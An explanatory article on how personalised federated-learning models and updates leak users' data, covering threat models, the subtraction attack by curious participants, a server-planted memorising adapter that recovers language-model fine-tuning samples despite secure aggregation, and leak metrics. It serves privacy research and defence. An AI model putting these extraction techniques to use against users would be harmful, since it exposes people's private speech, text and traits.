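# Privacy threats in federated learning: what personalised client models leak about their users' data

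## How federated learning makes a personalised model for each user

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many phones, computers or institutions. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into an improved shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos and messages on a phone are good training data but are also private. The server gets only numbers that the client calculated from its data, but when a copy of the model has trained on one person's speech or writing, those numbers can carry traces of who that person is, what traits they have and what they said.

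Google uses federated learning to train some of its speech models, according to an undated Google help page. The phone saves the owner's audio locally, a training algorithm on the phone learns from it, and Google combines the result with those from all the other participating devices. Google uses the same method to improve the detector that wakes Google Assistant when someone says "Hey Google". According to Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve*, the phone temporarily stores short recordings of activations and near-activations for this purpose. The phone transmits a "summary of the model changes", in Google's words as quoted by the news site 9to5Google.

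Suppose a phone's owner has an accent that its speech recogniser handles badly. While plugged in and on wi-fi, the phone trains its copy of the model on the owner's recordings. The trained copy is a personalised model, which recognises the owner's voice better than the version the phone received. The phone sends back the changed weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) but no audio.

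### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same four steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, θ0.
2. Each of these clients trains on its own data, starting from θ0, and ends up with a different model, θ1.
3. The client returns either θ1 or the update, which is the difference θ1 − θ0.
4. The server averages what comes back, counting a client with more training examples more heavily, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

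The server gets the same information whether a client sends its model or its update in step 3, because the server sent out θ0 and can add or subtract it to convert one into the other.

A model with a single weight is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the weight start at 1.0, and let three clients with equal amounts of data return 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5. The average is 1.2, and that is the new global model. Anyone who sees only the 1.2 learns that the clients, on balance, pushed the weight upwards. The server, however, received three numbers. Subtracting 1.0 from each gives +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, and each of these changes still describes one client. If the third client had held twice as many examples as either of the others, the average would have been 1.275, with the three separate changes just as visible as before. A real model has thousands or millions of weights, so a real update is a list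 of that many changes, all produced by one person's data. (Secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, exists to hide the separate entries.)

McMahan and colleagues described two versions of step 2, and the difference matters for privacy. In the simpler one, FedSGD, the client calculates a single gradient over its data. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes. The server then moves the global model a small distance against the average gradient. This is equivalent to each client taking one training step, θ1 = θ0 − ηg, and the server averaging the results. Here g is the client's gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The client's update is −ηg, so anyone who has the update and knows η can calculate the exact gradient.

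In the other version, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many steps before it sends anything. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps. McMahan and colleagues did this to save communication, since phones have fast processors but slow upload links. It cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), lists FedAvg as the most widely used way of combining clients' work.

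A FedSGD update is a single gradient calculated from a known model and the user's data, so an observer can work backwards from it to the data more easily. A FedAvg update is harder to work backwards from because it adds up many steps, each calculated at a slightly different model. But those steps also bring the model closer to the one that best fits the user's data. Suppose the single weight from the earlier example starts at 1.0, and a weight of 2.0 would best fit a client's data. With an error of ½(w − 2)², the gradient at 1.0 is −1, and a learning rate of 0.2 moves the weight to 1.2. A second step moves it to 1.36, and after ten steps it is 1.89. The weight is then close to the user's own value, so an observer can estimate that value without knowing the learning rate.

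### Why clients need different models

The global model is an average, so it suits some users poorly. In the example with three clients, one client's data moved the weight from 1.0 down to 0.9, but the averaged weight it gets back is 1.2, which suits it worse than the starting value. Real data also differ between users. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard test collections, including one of handwritten characters grouped by writer, in which people have distinct handwriting and contribute very different amounts of data. In collections of text grouped by speaker, each person's text is narrow in style and topic. Both kinds of variation make a single shared model harder to train and increase the demand for personal ones.

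In *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) compared a single shared model with personalised ones in a simple linear setting. Every client's data pass through the same transformation, which extracts a few useful features, and each client has its own rule for turning those features into an answer. The best single model applies the average of all the clients' rules, which leaves an error that grows with the distance between the individual rules and that average. A model with one rule per client brings the error to zero. Clients generally can't solve the problem by training alone, because most have too little data. Personalisation methods therefore all try to combine what is learned from many clients with something specific to each one, and they differ in which part goes back to the server.

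### What leaves the device under each method

**Fine-tuning everything** is the simplest method. The client takes the global model and trains all of its weights on the user's data. If the client fine-tunes a finished global model for its own use, nothing needs to leave the client. The Pixel 7 phone has a personalised speech recognition feature that, as Google describes it, learns on the device, under a setting separate from those for federated learning. If the fine-tuning is step 2 of a training round, the client sends the server either the whole personalised model or an update from which the server can rebuild it. An ordinary FedAvg round therefore produces a personalised model for every participant and sends it to the server, even when personalisation isn't the goal.

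**A shared body with a private head** splits the model in two. The early layers, the body, turn raw input into general features, and the last layers, the head, turn those features into an answer. In FedPer, described in the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), the client downloads the body, joins it to the head it kept from earlier rounds, trains both together and returns only the body. FedRep, by Collins and colleagues, trains the two parts in sequence. The client first takes many training steps on its head while keeping the body fixed, then updates the body using the new head and returns only the body.

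The head never leaves the device under either scheme. *Lightweight Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* (2025) uses the same split, keeping the deep layers on the device "without aggregation or sharing", and *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) still uses FedPer as a standard baseline. The body that the client returns is also personal, because the client trained it on the user's data with gradients that passed through the user's private head.

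In **Ditto** (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020), each client trains two models. One is a copy of the global model, which the client handles as in FedAvg. The other, v, is the user's personal model. The client trains v to minimise its error on the user's data plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖v − w‖², for differing from the global model w. When λ is zero, the client trains v on the user's data alone, and as λ grows, v moves closer to w. For the user whose best value was 2.0, and a global weight of 1.2, the personal weight is 1.6 when λ is 1 and about 1.27 when λ is 10.

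Ditto's personal model v never leaves the device. The client sends back only the difference between its ordinary copy and the global model. Li and colleagues correctly point out that this adds no privacy risk to standard federated learning. It doesn't reduce the risk either, because the ordinary copy has trained on the same recordings or messages, and the client sends the same update it would have sent under FedAvg.

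**One model per cluster** suits populations that fall into groups, such as readers who follow politics and readers who follow sport. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), in which the server sends every client all the cluster models. The client tests each one on its own data, trains the one with the lowest error, and returns its gradient or trained model with the number of the cluster it chose. In a version described in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), the client also returns the number of training examples. IFCA therefore transmits more about the user than FedAvg does. The cluster number takes only two bits if there are four clusters, but it places the user in a group, and if the groups follow interests or accents,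 it almost directly reveals a trait.

Adapters reduce the number of weights that a client trains. Personalising a full model requires holding two copies of it in the device's memory, which limits how large the model can be, according to *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022). With LoRA, a common kind of adapter, the client freezes the large model and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The client may send the adapter to the server for averaging, or keep it private and send only updates to the shared weights, if there are any. Although the adapter is small, anyone who has the frozen model and receives a user's adapter can combine them to get that user's complete personalised model.

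### Why weights carry information

Training changes a weight in proportion to the model's error and to that weight's part in causing it. In the single-weight example, the gradient was w − 2, which is the error. If the user's data had already fitted the value 1.0, the gradient would have been zero and the weight would not have moved. An update therefore shows where the global model was wrong about this user, and in which direction. The weights that handle vowels barely change for a speaker whose vowels the recogniser already gets right, but they change a lot for the speaker with the unfamiliar accent. Those changes are similar from one recording to the next, so they add up, while random differences between recordings tend to cancel out.

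With some models, the update a client sends directly reveals some of the user's data. McMahan and colleagues gave an example in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning. If a text model has separate weights for each word in its vocabulary and the client sends the total gradient, only the words the user typed have non-zero entries, so the server can tell which words they were. In a dense network, where every example affects every weight, the sum of many gradients is harder to attack, though they acknowledged that attacks were still possible.

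An update can never contain more information than the data it came from, and it generally contains much less, but what it does contain may still be sensitive. For example, an update that has lost nearly every word of a conversation may still carry the speaker's accent, which takes far less information to convey.

The size of an update is a poorer guide than its direction to what the model learned. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a data-protection guide, notes that a large change in the weights may mean that the model learned a lot from the data, or only that training was noisy or unstable. Even so, it describes weights and gradients as numbers that "encapsulate the knowledge and patterns" of the training data. By contrast, the background chapter of the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues states that model updates "do not reflect private or personal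 information about the users", although the survey also catalogues attacks that extract such information.

### Where the method is in use

Google's keyboard for Android, Gboard, was among the first large deployments of federated learning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds in which hundreds to thousands of phones downloaded a model, trained it on what their owners had typed and uploaded updates to be averaged immediately. Apple built a system for Siri's personalised speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard, and Meta built one in which phones calculate the gradients. The published accounts of these systems date from 2021 and 2022, and either company may have changed its system since. Groups of hospitals have trained models jointly on medical records, and banks have done so on payment data to detect fraud. According to Google's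 help page, most of its speech models still learn from audio that users have agreed to let it store on its servers.

Gboard has since adopted a new production system in which phones no longer train models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and the training runs in trusted execution environments, which are sealed compartments on Google's servers. These release only results with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change them. The reasons for the switch were partly practical. For a Japanese language model, the old system reached 8.5 million devices in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six. For models that Google trains this way, a user's individual update exists only inside the sealed compartment,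 so the phone never sends one.

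## Who can see a client's model and what they hold

In most federated learning systems, the client sends out its model update, and what the update reveals depends on who receives it. The company that runs the server may receive every user's update separately, while another user's phone receives only averages. Someone who downloads a finished model from the internet has only that model and no record of how it changed. A threat model specifies which messages an observer holds, what it may do to the training and what it knows beforehand.

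*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, defines observers by the machine they can access. The "server" is anyone with full control of the server computer, whether through their job or by breaking in. The "client" is anyone with full control of a client device. A company's good intentions therefore aren't enough to protect users' data, because an intruder on its server holds the same updates as the company.

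| Observer | What they hold | What they may do | What they may know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | The global model and each client's model or update, in every round | Follow the protocol and analyse what arrives | The training settings; often public data of the same kind |
| Server that alters the model | The same, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Change the model it sends, for everyone or for one client | The same |
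| Curious participant | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own update | Compare successive global models | How many clients took part |
| Eavesdropper | Any messages it can intercept and read | Listen | The sender's network address |
| Outsider with a published model | One personalised model or adapter, and usually the base model | Query it and inspect its weights | Who published it |

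### A server that follows the protocol

An honest-but-curious server sends out the correct global model and correctly averages what clients send back, but keeps copies to study. Under the strict definition in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server may not modify the model, the error function or the training procedure, or interfere with what runs on the client. It still has its copies of what clients sent, and it knows how they trained because it also sent them the training program. *GUIDE* (2025) points out that clients can't detect this snooping because it all happens after the upload.

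How much the server collects about one person depends on the kind of client. When the clients are organisations such as hospitals, there are typically 2 to 100 of them, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. The server can identify each one, and each may take part in every round, so the server can collect a series of updates from the same hospital. When the clients are phones, there may be millions. The server is not supposed to use identifiers, and each phone will probably take part only once in a training task, though in practice some may return a few times. Daly and colleagues report that no phone took part more than eight times in the 5,000 rounds Google used to train an English model on its old keyboard system.

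The server in that old system could directly access what phones uploaded, so Google added secure aggregation. With substantial effort, a phone's owner could check that the phone applied the protection, but could not check what the server ran.

Some kinds of personalisation rule out secure aggregation. Röder et al. (2026), in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators*, group organisations with similar updates to detect cyberattacks that hit several of them. The server has to see each update to compare it with the others, so Röder et al. call secure aggregation "structurally incompatible" with their method. They also warn that more information leaks as the server observes the same client over many rounds.

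*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) treats the server as fully trusted and considers only curious clients as a threat. That assumption may be reasonable for a consortium with a neutral coordinator, but it doesn't suit a phone company that runs its own servers well.

### What another participant can calculate

A participant never receives another client's update, but it can work out an average of the others' updates. Suppose c clients, one of them curious, take part in round t. Each calculates one gradient, and the server updates the global model with the average gradient G, so that θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηG.

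1. It receives θ_t at the start of the round and θ_{t+1} afterwards. If it knows the learning rate η, it can calculate G = (θ_t − θ_{t+1})/η.
2. G is the sum of all the gradients divided by c, so cG is the sum.
3. It subtracts its own gradient, g_own, and divides what is left among the other c − 1 clients:

R = (cG − g_own)/(c − 1)

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this subtraction to attack other participants. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives it in the form above.

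We can check this with the single-weight model from the previous section. Three clients start from 1.0 and return 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5. If η is 0.2, their gradients were −1, +0.5 and −2.5, and the new global weight is 1.2. If the second client is the curious one, it computes G = (1.0 − 1.2)/0.2 = −1, and then R = (3 × (−1) − 0.5)/2 = −1.75. This is the average of the other two clients' gradients, −1 and −2.5. But the second client can't recover the two gradients, since +1 and −4.5 would give the same average.

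Without the third client, the average gradient is −0.25 and the global weight becomes 1.05. The second client calculates R = (2 × (−0.25) − 0.5)/1 = −1, which is the first client's gradient. With two clients, the subtraction gives each one everything an honest-but-curious server would have.

The method also works with FedAvg. The participant uses updates in place of gradients and doesn't need η, but it does need to know how the server weighted the clients. If the third client had twice as much data as each of the others, the average update would be +0.275, and the second client should calculate (4 × 0.275 + 0.1)/3 = 0.40. If it wrongly assumed equal weights, it would get 0.46.

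The number of partners matters a lot for organisations. If two hospitals train a model together, each can see everything in the other's update. Three hospitals have some protection, but if one drops out of a round, the other two can see each other's exact updates for that round.

Phones are much safer from each other. Shrikanth and colleagues assume that every client receives both θ_t and θ_{t+1}, but a phone receives the global model only in the rounds it joins. In Google's old keyboard system, a phone waited at least 561 rounds between turns, with 6,500 phones in each round. Other phones therefore made more than 3.6 million contributions between the two models it received.

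Between these extremes, some kinds of information take a larger mixture to hide than others. Melis and colleagues found that their attacks on photo models weakened once there were more than about a dozen participants, but with 30 participants they could still identify many online reviewers. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from R, though fewer as the amount of text in the mixture grew.

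Participants can also cooperate. If k of them do, they can subtract their own gradients from the sum and divide by c − k to get the average over the remaining participants. If all but one cooperate, they get the last one's gradient exactly. This works even against secure aggregation if the server joins in, because the server has the sum and the cooperating participants supply their own gradients. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) sets the case aside as "hardly realistic", since clients are numerous and spread around the world. That is a fair reply if the attacker has to recruit real people, but a weaker one if the attacker can register fake clients, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes among the known threats.

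A participant may go beyond subtraction and manipulate its own gradients to make other clients' data easier to reconstruct. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) calls such a participant a "maliciously curious client" and reports that some standard defences made the leak worse. In a milder attack by Melis and colleagues, the attacker trains its copy of the model to recognise a trait of interest as well as to do the shared task. The global model then learns to separate data with the trait from data without it, and other clients' gradients show the difference more clearly. Melis and colleagues still classed this attacker as honest-but-curious because it sends only well-formed messages. Whether a system that is secure against honest-but-curious participants is also secure against this attacker therefore depends on the definition its designers used.

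### A server that alters the model

Clients normally load whatever model the server sends them, and the attack in *No More Guessing* (2026) relies on this. The server changes the weights but may not add layers or alter how they connect. It needs no public data, only the range of values the inputs can take. The attack assumes FedSGD with each client's whole dataset in one gradient, which is simpler than most real training.

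Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave the server more freedom and tested the attack under harder conditions. Ten clients, each with 800 training samples, fine-tune adapters on a language model, and secure aggregation hides their individual updates. The server supplies an adapter with a memorising component, in which each sample changes mainly its own small group of weights. The server can therefore recover the samples one at a time after training, whereas ordinarily all the samples change the same weights and their effects blur together. The component's output cancels out inside the model, so the model works as well as before.

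The server gets around secure aggregation by sending this adapter to one chosen client and a nearly inactive version to the other nine. For a single weight, the chosen client's update might be +0.5 and everyone else's 0. The server sees only the sum, but here the sum equals the chosen client's update.

Shi and colleagues reported recovering 59% to 79% of the training samples, but only 53% in one setting that used the common AdamW optimiser. AdamW also made the recovered wording less exact. To prepare the adapter, the server needs public text that resembles the clients' data, and its results depend on how closely the text matches.

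*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that clients can detect a tampering server by inspecting the model or the gradients for anomalies. A client that watched only the model's accuracy would miss this attack. A client that inspected the adapter might notice that its design isn't standard, and clients that compared the models they received would find that one was different. But comparing models would only stop the server from singling out a client. If the server sent the memorising adapter to all ten clients, it could still recover samples, but it wouldn't know whose they were.

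Some servers fall between the two kinds. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) considers a server that specifies an architecture with extra trainable weights that mark the position of each image patch. These weights make the clients' images easier to recover from LoRA updates. The paper calls this server honest-but-curious because choosing the architecture is part of a server's job and the extra weights also improve the model. This fits the literal definition, but the weights expose the images just as much whether the designer chose them for accuracy or for leakage.

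When clients can't trust the server, one option is to run its work inside sealed hardware, which stops the operator from reading updates or changing the code. But *DIST-FL* (2026) found that operators of existing systems could still manipulate what goes in and out, or roll the system back to an earlier state. Suppose an operator could run the same round twice, once with all three clients from the example and once without the third. The sums would be +0.6 and +0.1, and the difference is the third client's update. Google's new system prevents this kind of replay. Daly and colleagues explain that after a failure, training can't restart from any point before the last published result.

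A breach of the sealed hardware would also expose more in Google's new system, because the hardware receives raw training examples. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* called this "strongly dispreferred" to sending gradients for that reason. An attacker who broke in could read the examples themselves without inferring anything from an update.

### Eavesdroppers and outsiders

An eavesdropper who can read a client's upload holds what the server holds for that client in that round. To compute the update from a returned model, the eavesdropper also needs θ0, which it can get by intercepting the download or by joining as a participant. If the connection is encrypted, the eavesdropper learns only when the client sent data and roughly how much.

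Outsiders get access after training has finished. A global model for phones may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who takes full control of one of them can read the weights. Those weights are an average over a great many people, so they reveal much less than a published personalised model. If a clinic fine-tunes a public language model on its own notes and posts the adapter online, anyone can download both without attacking the training and have the same pair, θ0 and θ1, that a server would have had. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies whether an attacker can tell which texts were in such a model's training data. In its experiments, adding a penalty to keep the adapter's weights small had no significant effect on the risk.

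### Which methods put a personal model in view

The same observer may hold a complete personal model under one personalisation method and nothing at all under another.

| Method | Server that sees each upload | Another participant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client trains and returns all weights | Complete personalised model | Mixture of the others; exact with two clients | Only if someone publishes the model |
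| Client fine-tunes for its own use and returns nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Only if someone publishes the model |
| Shared body, private head | Personalised body without the head | Mixture of bodies | The averaged body |
| Ditto | The ordinary trained copy, not the personal model v | Mixture of ordinary copies | The averaged model |
| One model per cluster | Trained cluster model and the choice of cluster | Mixture within each cluster, sometimes a single client | The averaged cluster models |
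| Adapter returned for averaging | Complete personalised model, if the server has the frozen model | Mixture of adapters; exact with two clients | Only if someone publishes the adapter |
| Adapter kept on the device | Updates to shared weights, if any | Mixture of those updates | Only if someone publishes the adapter |

If secure aggregation works as intended, the server has little more than the mixture in the third column. It gets the sum of all the clients' updates and, unlike a participant, has no update of its own to subtract.

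Clustering weakens the protection clients get from being averaged with many others. Because every client in IFCA receives all the cluster models, a participant can follow changes in clusters it doesn't belong to. Ten clients spread over four clusters average 2.5 per cluster. If the server averages models and only one client chose a cluster in a round, that cluster's new model is that client's trained model. The participant doesn't have to subtract anything to get it, although it may not know that the cluster had only one member.

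### What an observer has to know

Descriptions of attacks often combine the assumption that the observer can see a single client's update with the assumption that the observer knows whose update it is. Either can be true without the other. Someone who runs a server for phones may see individual updates without knowing whose they are. An attack on one of those updates might show that the user speaks with a Scottish accent, but the user would remain unknown until something connected the update to a name. In a group of hospitals, everyone already knows the names but may not be able to see individual updates. With three hospitals, for example, each knows which other two contributed to the combined update but can't separate their contributions.

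A further assumption is that the attacker has public data. To recognise an accent from an update, an attacker generally needs examples of what updates from speakers with that accent look like, which it can make by training copies of θ0 on public recordings labelled by accent. Melis and colleagues state this requirement, but others leave it out. According to *GUIDE*, some attacks that appear to need no outside data rely on a generative model already trained on such data.

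A sample of the target's own data helps an attacker much more. With a recording of a particular politician, an attacker could fine-tune θ0 on it and look for an update that resembles the result. This could reveal whose update it is, but only for people whose recordings the attacker already has.

Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, tested an attacker who has the global speech model, one personalised model from the target speaker, and a collection of other personalised models. The attacker tries to work out which models in the collection, if any, also come from the target. It has no audio of the target, so it runs 32 minutes of speech from unrelated people through the models and compares their responses. One of the two attacks also required 1,300 personalised models, labelled by speaker, for training. A match links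 two models to the same speaker, but it identifies that person only if the attacker already knows whose model the first one was.

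## What counts as a leak and how it is measured

An attacker can link two personalised models to the same speaker, as Tomashenko and colleagues did, without learning the speaker's name, accent or words. Researchers use "leak" for the link and for each of these details, and an attack can reveal one without the others. To compare attacks, we need to know which kind of leak each one achieved and how much better it did than guessing.

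### Five kinds of leak

**Linkage** is deciding that two models or updates come from the same person. Even if a server deletes all account names from the updates it receives, an attacker who can link them could still gather everything one phone sent over several months and combine what each update revealed about the owner into one unnamed profile.

**Identification** means linking a model or update to a named person. Successful identification may reveal little else about them. For example, an attacker who matches an update to a politician with a well-known voice may learn only that she uses a particular phone feature.

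**Attribute inference** is predicting a trait of the user. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that an attacker can do this without finding the user's record. For example, if an attacker knows that one of ten updates came from its neighbour, and all ten show signs of the same illness, it learns about the neighbour's illness even if it can't tell which update is the neighbour's.

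Property inference is a related attack in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. Domingo-Ferrer thinks the literature overstates most attacks on trained models, and he sees little threat to individuals from this one. He makes an exception for federated learning, because a phone's training data may describe only its owner, in which case a property of the data is a trait of the owner.

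**Membership inference** is deciding whether a given record or person was in the training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks, defines it as a game. A referee trains a model and flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training data, and on tails, a new one from the same population. The attacker gets the record and the model and guesses how the coin landed.

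The attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents by winning this game, because it already holds the record. If the record is a recording of a Scottish speaker, the attacker could already hear the accent. Attribute inference can also succeed where membership inference fails. An update may clearly show the accent even when the attacker can't tell whether a particular sentence was among the recordings, because all the speaker's sentences moved the weights in similar directions. Membership does reveal a trait when everyone in the training data shares it. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with Parkinson's disease, anyone whose recording was in the data has the disease.

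The attacker can also try to infer whether a person's data, rather than a particular record, were used in training. Salem and colleagues say this is easier because the attacker is looking for traces of a whole group of records. In one version, the attacker needs none of the actual records, only a good idea of what that person's data look like. A positive result on a global model means that the person took part in training, while on a personalised model, which is trained on one person's data, it identifies the user.

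**Reconstruction** is recovering the training data itself, whereas a membership test can only confirm that a sentence the attacker already has was in the training data. When there are few possibilities, an attacker with a reliable membership test can reconstruct the data by trying each one. For example, Salem and colleagues describe tests in which researchers plant a phrase such as "the PIN is" followed by four digits, which leaves only 10,000 PINs to try. Domingo-Ferrer notes that this kind of search becomes infeasible once a record holds about 64 bits of information, and even a short recording holds far more. Reconstruction does not always identify the user, since a recovered message like "I'll be ten minutes late" could have come from anyone.

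### When the attacker could have guessed anyway

Suppose a phone's country setting is Australia, and an attacker correctly infers from its update that the owner has an Australian accent. If nine in ten people with that setting have the accent, an attacker who guessed from the setting alone, without seeing the update, would be right 90% of the time.

One view is that the update leaks only what it adds to this baseline. Salem and colleagues express it as the attacker's advantage:

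Adv = (P − G)/(1 − G)

Here P is the attacker's success rate with the model or update, and G is the success rate the attacker could reach from prior knowledge alone. If the accent attack is right 92% of the time against a baseline of 90%, its advantage is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Against a baseline of 50%, the same 92% gives an advantage of 0.84.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, showed how much of an attack's success a baseline can explain. They trained one model on 50,000 hospital records and another on 50,000 census records, then gave attackers people's records with one sensitive value missing. They compared the attacks with imputation, which predicts the missing value from the rest of the record and general statistics, without using the model. For race in the census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation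 was right 82% of the time. One published attack had an accuracy of 65%. Two attacks that relied on the model's confidence and ignored how common each race was had an accuracy of 6%. The best attack reached 83% by combining the model's confidence with the imputation estimate.

These attackers could only query the model. A federated server can also read the weights, and Jayaraman and Evans found that this matters. They used the activity of the neurons that responded most strongly to the sensitive value as a score. They had each attacker pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, from a population that was 28% Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks.

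| Similar records the attacker had beforehand | Imputation, without the model | Imputation plus the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

An attacker who already had many similar records gained almost nothing from the weights, but an attacker with only 50 records did twice as well with the weights as without them. An evaluation that gives every attacker a large reference collection would miss this leak.

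If an employer correctly concludes that someone has an illness and turns them down for a job, it may make no difference to that person whether the conclusion came from a model or from population statistics. Jayaraman and Evans accept that, but they argue that researchers still have to separate the two cases because the remedies differ. Withholding a record helps if the danger comes from its presence in the training data, but not if the danger comes from general patterns. When they removed the records of the most exposed hospital patients, about 39 per run, and retrained the model, about 23 of those patients were still exposed.

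I think both sides are right, but about different questions. Harm to the user depends on whether the attacker's guess is correct and confident enough to act on, while the federated system's contribution to that harm depends on what the update added to what the attacker already knew. Someone deciding how to protect updates needs to know what the update added, since protecting it can't hide an accent that the country setting reveals.

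The finding that many attacks only impute may not carry over to federated updates. Jayaraman and Evans studied models trained on 50,000 people, and attackers mostly learned about the population from them. Patients outside the training data were about as exposed as those in it. A single client's update comes from that user's own data, so it can reveal something specific to them, and withholding the update would help protect them. The study is a good reason to compare attacks on updates with an imputation baseline, but it doesn't show that they will fail to beat it.

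A high baseline can also hide the users a leak could harm most. If the accent attack worked perfectly, average accuracy would rise only from 90% to 100%, but the entire rise would come from the one user in ten whose accent doesn't match the country setting, such as a recent immigrant. Jayaraman and Evans found similar cases in the hospital data. In one run, 76 patients whom imputation predicted to be non-Hispanic scored very high on the attack that used the weights, and 41 of them were Hispanic.

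The baseline also depends on what the observer already knows. A server may know a phone's country and be able to guess the user's accent from it, while a stranger who downloads a published adapter may not. The same weights would then leak the accent to the stranger but not to the server.

### Measuring guesses about traits

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct, and the simplest baseline for it is the majority class, the most common answer. With n_j people in class j and N people in total, always giving that answer achieves

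majority baseline = max_j n_j / N

*Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues, 2021) uses a test set of 553 men and 212 women, so the baseline accuracy from always guessing "man" is 553/765, or 72%. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven class sizes by averaging the accuracy within each class. Always guessing "man" gets every man right and every woman wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

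Mdhaffar and colleagues sorted personalised speech models into two groups without using any gender labels, then checked whether the groups corresponded to men and women. Their measure was cluster purity:

purity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |c_i ∩ t_j|

To compute purity, we count the members of the most common class t_j in each cluster c_i, add up the counts and divide by the number of people. Suppose seven men and three women fall into two clusters, one with six men and one woman and the other with one man and two women. The purity is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. If the clusters had instead been four men with one woman and three men with two women, the purity would have been 0.7, which is the share of men. Purity is never below the share of the largest class, and it rises as the number of clusters grows, reaching 1 when everyone has their own cluster.

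The purity of 0.96 that Mdhaffar and colleagues reported therefore has a floor of 0.72, not 0.5. The score is 0.24 above that floor out of a possible 0.28, an advantage of about 0.86, which is still a strong result.

### Measuring matches

A linkage attack gives each pair of models a similarity score and declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold θ. It can make two kinds of error:

P_fa(θ) = different-speaker pairs declared a match / all different-speaker pairs

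P_miss(θ) = same-speaker pairs not declared a match / all same-speaker pairs

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the false-match rate P_fa(θ) equals the miss rate P_miss(θ). An attacker who guesses at random has an EER of 50%, and a perfect one has 0%.

An EER measures how well one attack works, and a better attack on the same models may have a much lower EER. Mdhaffar and colleagues got an EER of about 48% when they compared the weights of speech models directly, but about 9% when they first trained a neural network to extract speaker information from the weights. An EER near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the models are safe.

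Papers on membership inference usually describe the same trade-off with the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real members that the attack finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. In terms of matching, TPR = 1 − P_miss and FPR = P_fa. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

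Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that neither AUC nor average accuracy shows whether an attacker can be confident about anyone. They tested a simple attack that guesses a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But for the 1% of pictures with the lowest errors, which it was most confident were in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest errors, which it guessed were not in the training data, it was right every time.

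Their alternative is to fix a low false-positive rate α, such as 0.1%, and report the best true-positive rate available:

TPR at α = max_θ { TPR(θ) : FPR(θ) ≤ α }

The simple attack scored 0% on this measure, which has since become the usual way to report membership inference. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats AUC as supplementary.

### Why an accurate match is usually wrong in a large pool

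Suppose an attacker has one personalised model from a target and wants to find the target's other model among those of 10,000 clients. The attack wrongly flags 1% of other clients' models and misses the right model 1% of the time. It will almost certainly flag the right model, but it will also flag about 100 wrong ones, so a flagged model is the target's only about 1% of the time. In a pool of 100 clients, the attack wrongly flags about one model, so a flagged model is the target's about half the time.

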